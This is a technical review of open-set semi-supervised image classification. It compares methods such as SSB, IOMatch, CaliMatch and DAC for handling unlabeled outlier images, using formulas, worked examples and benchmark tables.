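Training on outliers as if they were inliers creates a conflict between the classifier, which pulls the features of foxes towards those of cats, and the detector, which works better when they are apart. SSB therefore places a projection head, a small two-layer network, between the shared features and the classifier, and another between the shared features and the detector. Each head can then pick out the features useful for its own task. Fan and colleagues tested this on the animal task with 25 labels per class.

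| Projection heads | Accuracy and AUROC without confident pseudo-labels | Accuracy and AUROC with them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.05%; 89.67% | 90.28%; 63.46% |
| One, shared by both tasks | 76.75%; 91.92% | 90.93%; 63.87% |
| One for each task | 78.47%; 90.92% | 91.65%; 94.76% |

Without separate heads, the pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 12 points and lowered the AUROC by 26. With separate heads, both improved. A shared head didn't help, so the benefit comes from the separation, not the extra layers. For the vehicles alone, the AUROC was 44.11% without heads, which is worse than chance, and 99.16% with separate heads. Without heads, the detector scored vehicles as more animal-like than the animals, as one would expect after training had labeled nearly all the vehicles as animals.

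SSB also trains the detector on confident negative labels. If the one-vs-all classifier for a class gives the light copy of an image a very low probability, training treats the image as a certain non-member of that class. In the notation used for OpenMatch, the loss for an unlabeled image u is

$$\mathcal{L}_{neg}(u)=-\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big(r_k(\alpha(u))<\theta\big)\,\log\big(1-r_k(A(u))\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big(r_k(\alpha(u))<\theta\big)}$$

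with θ = 0.01. Suppose the light copy of the fox gets 0.31 from the cat classifier, 0.40 from the dog classifier and 0.004 from the horse classifier. Only "horse" is below θ, so the fox becomes a training example for "not a horse". If the heavy copy gets 0.10 for "horse", the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. A truck that scores below 0.01 for all three classes trains all three classifiers to reject it.

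These labels are much safer than ordinary pseudo-labels, because "not a horse" is true of foxes, trucks, cats and dogs. Fan and colleagues found that these labels raised the AUROC from 90.03% to 94.76%, while ordinary pseudo-labels for the detector lowered it slightly, to 89.69%. But the fox gets no "not a cat" label, because the cat classifier gave it 0.31, so the labels don't help with the fox where the detector is weakest.

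The results suggest the same limit. The negative labels raised the AUROC for vehicles, which were in the unlabeled pool, from 89.78% to 99.16%, but the AUROC for outliers from other datasets stayed at about 90.3%.

Fan and colleagues list SSB's weaker detection of new kinds of outliers as a limitation and attribute it to overfitting by the detector. On CIFAR-100 with 80 seen classes and 25 labels per class, the detector's AUROC was 90.25% for kinds of outliers in the unlabeled pool and 73.18% for new kinds. FixMatch's confidence scored 71.37% on the new kinds, so the trained detector added less than two points. On ImageNet-30, confidence detected new kinds better than SSB did, at 86.11% against 81.77%. The detector did best when it trained only during the last 37 of the 512 epochs, which also fits the overfitting explanation. They also list as a limitation that SSB can't handle classes of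 very unequal size, because it would probably confuse inliers from rare classes with outliers.

### One extra class for all outliers

SSB still gives every outlier a wrong label. In IOMatch, Li and colleagues instead add a "none of these" class and train on it, so a correct label is available for every image. They argue that "a bad detector is worse than no detector at all", because the inliers it rejects are never used to correct it. IOMatch therefore makes no final decision about which images are outliers, and its training labels reflect that uncertainty.

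For the light copy of each image, it combines the softmax probabilities p_k with the one-vs-all probabilities r_k into a target with K + 1 entries:

$$\tilde q_k=p_k\,r_k\quad(1\le k\le K),\qquad \tilde q_{K+1}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\,(1-r_j)$$

Each p_j is split between class j and the extra class, so the K + 1 entries sum to one. The fox has the same softmax probabilities as before, and its one-vs-all probabilities are 0.31, 0.40 and 0.02.

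| Class | Softmax p | One-vs-all r | Combined target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.976 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Horse | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| None of these | | | 0.69 |

The target trains an open-set classifier, which has K + 1 outputs, on the heavily augmented copy of the image. This loss includes an image only if the largest entry of its target is above 0.5, as the fox's is. The ordinary classifier over the K seen classes trains only on unlabeled images with a confidence above 0.95 and an outlier probability below 0.5, so it doesn't train on the fox's "cat" label. The total loss adds the ordinary labeled loss, the one-vs-all loss on labeled images and these two unlabeled losses, each with a weight of one. All parts train together from the start, without OpenMatch's warm-up.

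IOMatch's rule for the ordinary classifier is almost the same as OpenMatch's test. When an image's confidence is above 0.95, its outlier probability is within 0.05 of 1 − r for the top class, so the two rules can disagree only when r is close to 0.5. The methods differ mainly in how they treat rejected images. OpenMatch leaves them out of the FixMatch loss until a later selection includes them, while IOMatch still uses them to train the open-set classifier and, through it, the features that all the classifiers share. When Li and colleagues removed one loss at a time, they found that the open-set loss was the most important.

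The IOMatch paper compares its method with 13 others, using 4 and 25 labels per class. The table gives seen-class accuracy, except in the last column, which gives IOMatch's balanced open-set accuracy.

| Seen / unseen classes | Labels per class | FixMatch | OpenMatch | Best other method | IOMatch | IOMatch, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 4 | 81.6% | 43.6% | 86.1% | 89.7% | 75.1% |
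| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 92.9% | 66.3% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 4 | 46.3% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 25 | 66.5% | 62.7% | 67.2% | 67.3% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 4 | 48.9% | 33.7% | 51.5% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 25 | 68.8% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 4 | 43.1% | 28.5% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 40.0% |
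| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 25 | 64.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 54.4% |

With four labels per class, IOMatch beat the best other method by 0.5 to 7.5 points. With 25 labels per class, it was at most a point ahead or behind. The best competitor was always a method with no special handling for outliers, usually SimMatch, which also compares images with one another. In the 2025 re-runs by Kong and colleagues, IOMatch was also ahead of FixMatch or level with it.

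IOMatch's balanced accuracies are far above those of the filters, which reached at most 50.6% on the animal task with four labels and 61.1% with 25. But in all eight settings, IOMatch would have scored higher by using its ordinary classifier and never flagging an outlier. With 50 seen classes and four labels per class, it would have scored 55.2% instead of 46.4%. Li and colleagues report that the two classifiers agree closely when the open-set classifier ignores its extra class, so the loss must come mostly from inliers that the open-set classifier assigns to that class.

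It is also doubtful that IOMatch gains anything from the outliers themselves. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes, with and without outliers in the unlabeled pool. With four labels per class, accuracy was 56.14% with outliers and 55.94% without. They credit this small gain to full use of the outliers, but the gain is about a tenth of the variation between their runs. With 25 labels per class, outliers lowered IOMatch's accuracy from 73.28% to 69.84%, about as much as they lowered FixMatch's. With four labels per class, IOMatch beats FixMatch even when the pool has no outliers, because its open-set classifier can learn from inliers that fall below FixMatch's threshold.

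Li and colleagues list two limitations of IOMatch. It uses the same fixed thresholds for every class, which may not suit complex tasks, and they tested it only on unlabeled data that contains every seen class.

### Other uses of an extra class

*Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* gives a reason why one class might be enough for many kinds of outliers. In the methods it tested, the features of outliers from different classes clustered together. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network suggested an explanation. For inliers the network relied on the object, such as the body of a cat, but for outliers it relied on color, edges and corners, which carry little information about the class.

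The method built on this observation represents each seen class by a prototype, the average feature vector of its labeled images. It first trains the network on the labeled images and on predicting how far an image has been rotated, which needs no labels. It then measures the distance from each unlabeled image to the nearest prototype and uses Otsu's method to pick out the distant images. Their average becomes an extra prototype, and training continues as an ordinary semi-supervised task with K + 1 classes.

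The method also trains on images below the confidence threshold. At each step, it finds the class with the lowest probability for each image and, if that probability is at most 0.05, labels the image as not belonging to that class. These negative labels accumulate, so an image can lose candidate classes until only one remains.

With 30% of the unlabeled images from unseen classes, the method reached 91.4% on the animal task and 72.5% on CIFAR-100. Fan and colleagues report 92.5% and 74.7% for SSB on what appears to be the same benchmark, so the extra prototype did no better than training on outliers under seen-class labels. The main ablation removes training losses and keeps the prototype, so it doesn't measure what the prototype contributes.

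Kong and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although they present their method mainly as a soft filter. They also build a target with K + 1 entries, using the agreement between their classifier heads in place of the one-vs-all probabilities, and train the shared features on it. Before they added soft rejection, this training raised seen-class accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.3% to 82.3% on ImageNet-30. The same loss also pushes images with similar features toward similar predictions, so the extra class may explain only part of the gain. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* describes a 2024 method, SCOMatch, that selects only the most reliable outliers for its extra class.

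### Inliers mistaken for outliers

An extra class labels outliers correctly but can mislabel inliers. If the cat classifier gives a blurred cat a score of only 0.2, IOMatch's target puts about 80% on "none of these", and training pushes the image's features away from those of other cats. Chen and colleagues argue in their 2026 work on gradients that this effect on inliers does more damage than the outliers do.

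They compared the gradients from unlabeled images with the direction in which correctly labeled data would move the network. Gradients from outliers were mostly at right angles to this direction, so they acted like noise. Gradients from difficult inliers with wrong labels often pointed the opposite way, because training pushes these images out of a class whose features they share. An outlier gradient at right angles to the labeled one may still improve the network's features without lowering the labeled loss, so the finding doesn't conflict with the perfect-filter test by Fan and colleagues.

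Chen and colleagues propose to remove only the part of the unlabeled gradient that opposes the labeled one:

$$\tilde g_U=g_U-\frac{g_U\cdot g_L}{|g_L|^2}\,g_L\quad\text{if } g_U\cdot g_L<0$$

With g_L = (1, 0) and g_U = (−0.4, 0.3), the correction gives (0, 0.3), whereas Fix-A-Step would have discarded the whole unlabeled gradient. Adding the correction to IOMatch raised seen-class accuracy on the animal task with five labels per class from 89.87% to 91.87%. In eight other CIFAR settings it added between 0.03 and 1.5 points, mostly within the variation between runs. The conflict with mistaken inliers may be real, but removing it from the gradients has changed accuracy little.

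### Soft labels and broader labels

Putting outliers in an extra class discards information about which seen classes they resemble, for example, that a fox is more like a cat than a horse. *OpenCoS* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2021) keeps this information by giving each detected outlier a soft label over the seen classes. It first trains a network without labels by contrastive learning, which teaches the network to match two altered copies of the same image among many others. It then averages the features of the labeled images in each class and measures the cosine similarity between each average and the features of each unlabeled image. An image counts as an outlier if its highest similarity is more than two standard deviations below the average for labeled images.

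The soft label for an outlier is

$$q_c(u)=\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}_c(u)/0.1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}_i(u)/0.1}}$$

where sim_c is the similarity to class c. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes seen, a photograph of a gazelle got 78% for "deer" and 17% for "horse". A pizza got about 10% for every class, which tells the network to favor none of them. Dividing by 0.1 makes small differences matter, so the gazelle's ratio between "deer" and "horse" corresponds to a similarity gap of only about 0.15.

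OpenCoS also runs the outliers through their own batch normalization layers, so they don't distort the statistics for inliers. Finally, it adds the most confident detected inliers to the labeled set. Park and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and an unlabeled pool in which 80% of the images were house numbers.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing method (ReMixMatch) on the whole pool | 22.53% |
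| With detected outliers removed | 50.87% |
| With soft labels for the outliers | 55.25% |
| With separate batch normalization | 56.70% |
| With confident inliers added to the labeled set | 58.02% |

Removing the outliers gave the largest gain, 28 points. Using them again with soft labels and separate batch normalization added about six more. House numbers resemble none of the ten classes, so their soft labels were probably spread almost evenly across those classes. If so, part of the six-point gain comes from training the network to be unsure about outliers, as Safe-Student does, rather than from features they share with the seen classes.

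Park and colleagues pretrained most of the competing methods with the same kind of contrastive training as OpenCoS. On CIFAR-10, with four labels per class and a pool made up mostly of everyday images from other classes, OpenCoS reached 69.38% accuracy and OpenMatch 62.71%. They also tested OpenCoS on nine groups of related ImageNet classes, with all of ImageNet as the unlabeled pool, and its gains over FixMatch ranged from about one point for dogs to more than five for foods. They expect smaller benefits with small networks because the method depends on contrastive training, which works better in large ones.

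An outlier's label can also be made broader instead of softer. For example, "mammal" is a correct label for a fox even if "fox" isn't a seen class. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) arranges the classes in a tree and gives an unlabeled image a pseudo-label for a whole branch when a specific class isn't justified. In one experiment, a model trained with the correct branch for every unlabeled image performed better on test images of the seen classes than a model trained with the labels of all the inliers. Outliers with correct broad labels can therefore improve the classification of seen classes, at least when the tree is available and the branch labels contain no errors.

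## The view that the confidence score is what needs repair

Filters, safe weighting and extra classes try to make up for a confidence score that lets outliers through. Another view is that the threshold is fine and the score should be repaired. If each confidence score equaled the probability that the pseudo-label was the image's true class, with outliers counting as errors, then at least 95% of the labels accepted at a threshold of 0.95 would be correct, however many outliers the pool contained. *C-Score* makes the related point that thresholding is reliable only if confident predictions are also valid.

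Softmax confidence doesn't have this property. In the earlier pool of 1,000 photographs, 95% of the accepted inliers had the right label, so the classifier's confidence was accurate for them. But the classifier was just as confident about 240 outliers, and only 66% of all the accepted labels were correct. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to repair the score by correcting the probabilities, comparing several classifiers and counting the evidence for each class.

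### Calibrating the classifier and the detector

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which sorts test images into M intervals by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

B_m is the set of images in interval m, n is the total number of images, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence in the interval. If a classifier gives 100 images a confidence of 0.97 and gets 80 right, its calibration error is 17%.

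According to *CaliMatch*, overconfidence lets wrong pseudo-labels pass the threshold and makes outlier detectors accept outliers. The method keeps OpenMatch's softmax classifier and one-vs-all detector and calibrates both during training. Calibrating afterwards would be too late because the wrong labels would already have affected the network.

One of its tools is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. With T = 1.5, the fox's logits of 6, 2 and 1 become 4, 1.33 and 0.67, and its confidence falls from 0.976 to 0.905, below the threshold. The classifier and the detector have separate temperatures, which both start at 1.5 and change during training.

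The other tool is label smoothing, which moves part of a label's probability to the other classes so that training pushes the network less strongly toward certainty. Ordinary label smoothing moves the same amount for every image. CaliMatch sets the amount from the network's recent accuracy. After each epoch, it sorts held-out labeled images into intervals by confidence and records the accuracy γ in each. A labeled training image then gets a target of γ for its true class, using the γ of the interval that contains its confidence, and (1 − γ)/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 classes. Suppose the network gives a labeled dog image a confidence of 0.97 but is right on only 80% of the held-out images in that interval. With three classes, the image's target becomes 0.80 for "dog" and 0.10 each for "cat" and "horse". CaliMatch computes smoothed targets for the detector in the same way.

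An unlabeled image enters the FixMatch loss only if it passes two tests:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,r_k>\tau_1=0.5\quad\text{and}\quad\max_k p_k>\tau_2=0.95$$

Here p_k and r_k are the softmax and one-vs-all probabilities after temperature scaling. The sum equals one minus the "none of these" entry of an IOMatch target. The fox's sum, using its earlier one-vs-all probabilities, is 0.905 × 0.31 + 0.063 × 0.40 + 0.032 × 0.02, or about 0.31, and it fails both tests.

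### From seen classes to unseen ones

CaliMatch includes a proof that better calibration brings training closer to the ideal. The proof assumes that accuracy differs from confidence by at most η at every confidence level. Let ε be the probability that a selected image is an outlier or has a wrong pseudo-label. The result is

$$\varepsilon\le 1-\min(\tau_1,\tau_2)+\eta$$

The gradient from the selected images then differs from the gradient from only the correctly labeled inliers among them by at most a constant times ε per selected image. With the default thresholds, ε is at most 0.5 + η, so up to half of the selected labels could be wrong even with perfect calibration.

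The assumption is a bigger problem than the loose bound. The proof applies it to the selected unlabeled images, which include outliers. An outlier's pseudo-label is always wrong, so a classifier that satisfied the assumption would make errors on at most 5% + η of the images above its threshold, and it wouldn't need a detector. But the network learns its calibration from images of seen classes, and the proof gives no reason to expect that calibration to carry over to a pool that contains foxes.

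Calibration on seen classes could still help indirectly. A higher temperature lowers the confidence of foxes as well as cats. With only two classes, T = 1.5 has the same effect on selection as raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.988, so it reduces contamination only if it rejects outliers at a higher rate than inliers. Smoothed labels also change the features that the classifier and the detector share, which might lower the network's confidence on images from unseen classes. The accuracy gain may instead come entirely from fewer wrong labels on inliers.

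### CaliMatch's accuracy and calibration

The tests used SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the table, 60% of the unlabeled images come from unseen classes, and each cell gives seen-class accuracy followed by calibration error, in percent.

| Dataset | Labels per class | Labels alone | FixMatch | OpenMatch | CaliMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 6 seen classes | 50 | 85.8; 20.3 | 94.2; 3.6 | 95.7; 2.6 | 96.6; 0.6 |
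| CIFAR-10, 6 seen | 400 | 77.0; 12.1 | 85.5; 11.6 | 86.2; 11.5 | 87.6; 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 seen | 100 | 60.2; 34.0 | 64.7; 25.7 | 65.7; 25.6 | 68.6; 2.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 100 seen | 100 | 39.7; 51.3 | 42.9; 40.8 | 44.0; 41.3 | 44.7; 23.3 |

Calibration error fell substantially, by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.9 points over OpenMatch. On ImageNet, with 500 seen classes and 150 labels for each, accuracy was 63.0%, which is 1.2 points above OpenMatch and 6.3 points above training on the labels alone. The accuracy gains are consistent but small, and the gain on TinyImageNet is within the variation between runs.

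These calibration errors come from test images of seen classes only, so they don't show whether confidence is any more accurate on outliers. The detection results are more direct evidence because they cover test images from every class. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are outliers with the share of outliers that are flagged.

| Dataset | F1, OpenMatch | F1, CaliMatch | Detector's calibration error, OpenMatch | Detector's calibration error, CaliMatch |
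|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.858 | 0.889 | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 12.6% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.696 | 0.687 | 33.8% | 11.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.688 | 0.691 | 39.6% | 23.8% |

The detector's probabilities became much more accurate, but except on SVHN it detected outliers no better. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, half of the test classes are unseen, so a detector that flagged every image would have an F1 of 0.667, and both methods barely beat that. Detection improved on CIFAR-10 with two other networks, from 0.740 to 0.784 with one and from 0.782 to 0.831 with the other. But those networks used training settings chosen for a smaller one, and one of them scored only 56.4% when trained on labeled data alone, against 77.0% for the smaller network.

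Removing one calibration at a time gives similar results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.57% with only the classifier calibrated, 86.47% with only the detector calibrated, and 87.62% with both. Calibrating the classifier mattered more on all four datasets, though calibrating the detector also added 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. Most of CaliMatch's gain therefore probably comes from better pseudo-labels on inliers. CaliMatch also needs labels for its reference accuracies. The held-out set was 10% of the training data. If that means 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it contained 3,000 labeled animals, more than the 2,400 used for training. A user with 150 labels would have to estimate γ from a handful of images.

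### Calibration is not the same as ranking

A threshold separates good labels from bad ones only if the good ones tend to score higher. Calibration concerns the size of the scores, and it can improve while their ranking gets worse. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports this for ordinary label smoothing, which improved test accuracy and calibration error but worsened outlier detection at every strength. Stronger smoothing did more harm.

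Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found the same kind of damage when a model uses its confidence to decline predictions that are likely to be wrong. On ImageNet, their models trained with label smoothing had to decline almost every image to keep errors among the accepted ones at 1%. They traced this to the slopes of the loss. Smoothing with strength α adds α(P − 1/K) on average to the slope for the predicted class's logit, where P is the chance that the prediction is correct and K is the number of classes. This extra downward push on the logit mainly reduces confidence in predictions that are likely to be right. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the push is 0.085 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and 0.03 for one with a 40% chance.

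CaliMatch may avoid this problem because it smooths doubtful images more. It takes 0.05 off the label of an image from an interval with 95% accuracy, and 0.60 off the label of one from an interval with 40% accuracy. A lower calibration error doesn't guarantee a better classifier, though. In CaliMatch's experiments, applying ordinary smoothing to both parts of OpenMatch cut the classifier's calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 11.5% to 7.4%, but accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.5% because the detector's training became unstable.

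### Disagreement between classifiers

Kong and colleagues compare several models to get information that one classifier's probabilities can't contain. They trained FixMatch models on CIFAR-100 with the same starting weights and the same 500 labels for 50 seen classes, but gave each model a different set of 20,000 unlabeled images, half of them outliers. The models mostly agreed on inliers and often disagreed on outliers, even though each could be confident on its own. The shared labeled images train every model to give an inlier the same label, whereas the label an outlier gets depends on which other outliers are in that model's unlabeled set.

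Training ten full models would cost ten times as much, so their method, DAC (*Diversify and Conquer*), attaches ten classifier heads to one shared feature extractor. Different unlabeled subsets don't make heads on the same features differ enough, so DAC trains them to differ with the loss

$$L_{div}=\sum_{i}L_{ssl}(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}I(g_i;g_j)$$

L_ssl is the FixMatch loss for head g_i, and λ is 0.5. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are independent. On labeled cats, the first term trains all ten heads to predict "cat". Trucks have no labels, so the second term can push one head towards "horse" and another towards "deer". This loss updates only the heads, because pulling the shared features in ten directions would hurt the main classifier.

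The consensus score for an image is the average over pairs of heads of

$$\exp\big(-\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert_1\big)$$

where the L1 distance ‖p_i − p_j‖₁ adds up the differences between two heads' probabilities, class by class. With two classes, heads at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) differ by 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which gives a score of about 0.20. Two identical heads give 1. If nine of the ten heads are certain that a fox is a cat and one is certain that it is a dog, the average is about 0.83, and an even split gives 0.52. The score also equals 1 if every head gives (0.5, 0.5), since they agree exactly, but the ordinary confidence threshold rejects that image. The two tests therefore complement each other, with confidence catching shared doubt and consensus catching confident contradiction.

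DAC then rescales the scores so that the lowest in the pool is 0 and the highest is 1, and averages them over time because early values are unreliable. It uses the results for the Otsu cut-off and soft weights described earlier. Because the rescaled scores are relative to the pool, the inlier with the least agreement would end up near 0 even in a pool without outliers. The soft weights therefore also limit the harm when the pool has few or no outliers.

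The ablation adds the parts one at a time. CIFAR-100 has 50 seen classes with 10 labels each, and ImageNet-30 has 20 seen classes with 1% of images labeled. Each cell gives seen-class accuracy and, if the model can flag outliers, balanced open-set accuracy.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| With ten heads | 60.4%; 41.5% | 74.1%; 50.1% |
| With heads trained to differ | 61.3%; 54.9% | 75.3%; 62.8% |
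| With differing heads and soft weights | 63.9%; 56.1% | 78.7%; 56.0% |
| With differing heads and open-set training of the features | 64.2%; 61.8% | 82.3%; 67.9% |
| With all parts | 65.4%; 63.3% | 84.4%; 74.3% |

Using ten heads helps little on its own, because heads that share features and a training loss end up making the same predictions. Training them to differ raises balanced accuracy by 13 points on both datasets, which is good evidence that their disagreement is informative. Using the disagreement only to weight pseudo-labels adds 2.6 points of seen-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on ImageNet-30. The largest single gain on ImageNet-30 comes from training the features on the extra class described earlier. The repaired score accounts for only part of the total gain over FixMatch, which is 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on ImageNet-30.

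DAC can't detect an outlier on which all the heads agree. If foxes share fur, whiskers and pointed ears with cats, training on labeled cats makes all ten heads classify foxes as cats too. The consensus score is then close to 1, and the fox gets full weight. Independently trained models might disagree about the fox, but DAC's heads all use the same features, and Kong and colleagues found them more alike than the separate models in their first experiment. The diversity loss also pushes the heads apart on inliers, and Kong and colleagues say the loss can make training unstable when there are few classes, as on CIFAR-10.

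The method has some success even when the outliers are related to the seen classes, though the similarity weakens its signal. Kong and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100 with outliers from the same broader groups as the seen classes. With 20 seen classes, balanced accuracy was 75.7% for DAC and 71.2% for IOMatch. With 60, it was 65.7% for DAC and 57.0% for IOMatch.

### Counting evidence for each class

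An evidence-based classifier gives each seen class k an amount of evidence e_k that is zero or more. Unlike softmax probabilities, these amounts have no fixed total. The method in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* adds one to each amount and calculates

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1),\qquad U=\frac{K}{S}$$

S is the total evidence strength and U is the uncertainty, which is 1 when there is no evidence. The probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S. The table uses invented amounts of evidence for three seen classes.

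| Image | Evidence for cat, dog, horse | Strength S | Probability of "cat" | Uncertainty U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Cat and dog together | 27, 27, 0 | 57 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.3, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Fox | 24, 3, 0 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The truck and the photograph with both animals have low confidence for different reasons, and U distinguishes them. The fox has as much evidence as the cat, so U doesn't distinguish those two. Training on labeled images increases evidence for the right class and penalizes evidence for the wrong ones, but no labeled image trains the network to assign little evidence to foxes.

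In each training batch, the method flags the 10% of images with the highest U as outliers. A flagged image gets no pseudo-label, and training pulls its features towards a central point, the hub. Other losses spread the seen classes evenly around the hub. A theorem shows that evidence stays low near the hub if the flagged images have little evidence, their features lie close to the hub, and evidence changes smoothly from point to point. The theorem doesn't cover an outlier whose features land far from the hub, among those of a seen class such as cat.

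Flagging a fixed 10% of the pool as outliers is also crude. If 40% of the pool were outliers, this could catch at most a quarter of them, and in a clean pool it would flag only inliers. On CIFAR-10, flagging 10% raised accuracy by 5.0 points with 4 labels per class and by 1.0 with 25, compared with flagging none. Flagging 20% raised it by 4.7 points with 4 labels per class and by 0.1 with 25.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows that evidence isn't a count of similar examples. Common training objectives push the network towards a fixed target that doesn't depend on the number of examples, so the uncertainty doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. The paper concludes that these methods work as energy-based outlier detectors, and that their uncertainty shouldn't be taken as a faithful measure of what the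 model doesn't know. If the evidence is the exponential of the logits, the total evidence determines both the energy and U. The fox's logits of 6, 2 and 1 then give U ≈ 0.007, while 1, −3 and −4 give U ≈ 0.52, although the softmax confidence is 0.976 in both cases. Shen and colleagues also note a concern from earlier work that evidence read directly from a network's output can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data.

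*Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) uses a related repair in open-set active learning, where a person labels selected images, including some outliers. It adds a positive constant to the softmax, so that shifting all the logits by the same amount changes the probabilities, and it also trains with evidence. The constant lowers confidence on images with little evidence, but it would do little to lower confidence on an image of a fox whose logits are as high as a cat's.

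### Rare seen classes that look like outliers

Any score that treats weak predictions as a sign of an unseen class will also flag seen classes that the model hasn't learned well. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) attributes this to how seldom rare classes occur in training, which makes the model's predictions for them uncertain, as they are for outliers. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, the features of rare classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with those of outliers, while the features of common classes stayed separate. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes both this error and the opposite one, in which models often assign outliers to common classes.

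In semi-supervised learning, the two errors can make each other worse. Suppose the unlabeled pool has 100 cats for every deer. The model gets many confident cat labels and improves on cats, while its deer fall below the threshold or get flagged as outliers. Foxes mislabeled as cats then make the cat class even larger. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning for Long-Tailed Medical Datasets* (2025) points out, for skin images, that detectors that combine their score with the classifier's probabilities inherit the classifier's bias. *LoFT* fine-tunes a pretrained model to get better calibrated pseudo-labels in this situation.

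The hub-and-spoke method addresses the imbalance mainly by spreading the seen classes evenly around the hub, which keeps common classes from taking up most of the feature space and squeezing the rare ones together. On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, this raised accuracy on rare classes from 33% to 64%. The method also weights pseudo-labeled images by how closely their features align with the direction in which pseudo-labels have pulled the class average away from the labeled average. The reasoning is that this drift is larger for rare classes, but the formula uses only directions, so a larger drift doesn't by itself give a larger weight.

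In the main tests, each labeled class has the same number of labels, but the unlabeled pool has different numbers of images per class and also includes images from unseen classes. The table gives accuracy with 10 labels per class.

| Dataset | Seen / unseen classes | FreeMatch | IOMatch | CaliMatch | Hub-and-spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 / 10 | 64.5% | 67.3% | 51.3% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 / 50 | 32.6% | 38.9% | 36.0% | 42.7% |
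| SVHN | 10 / 10 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Food-101 | 101 / 50 | 19.6% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 / 50 | 27.4% | 9.0% | 15.2% | 27.5% |

CaliMatch does badly under these conditions. One likely reason is that it estimates γ for all classes together, so an interval with 80% accuracy may combine cats at 95% with deer at 40%. It also has far fewer labels here than in its own tests. IOMatch's results vary widely, which fits the idea that outlier scores are fragile when classes are unequal.

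The hub-and-spoke method has the highest accuracy in every row, but FreeMatch, which has no mechanism for handling outliers, is within 0.2 points on Food-101 and ImageNet-100. Its largest lead over the next-best method is 3.25 points, over FixMatch on CIFAR-100. The hub-and-spoke method was statistically significantly better than FixMatch in three of ten comparisons, covering five datasets at two label counts, and statistically tied in the other seven, with three runs each.

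Most of the improvement also comes from parts other than the evidence score. On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, the geometry and the weighting raised accuracy from 38.2% to 54.3%. Flagging uncertain images and pulling them to the hub raised it further, to 56.9%. That step added about two points on average on CIFAR-10 and half a point on CIFAR-100. It also raised pseudo-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47% to 60%, so the score seems to remove many bad labels, though the classifier gains little from this.

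### Uncertainty about the class and about membership

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no repair of this kind can fully succeed. A classifier's uncertainty is about which seen class an image belongs to, while detecting an outlier requires knowing whether it belongs to any of them. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that the network uses to tell them apart. Better calibration would make the network's confidence in cat versus dog more accurate, but that confidence still wouldn't measure whether the image shows either animal.

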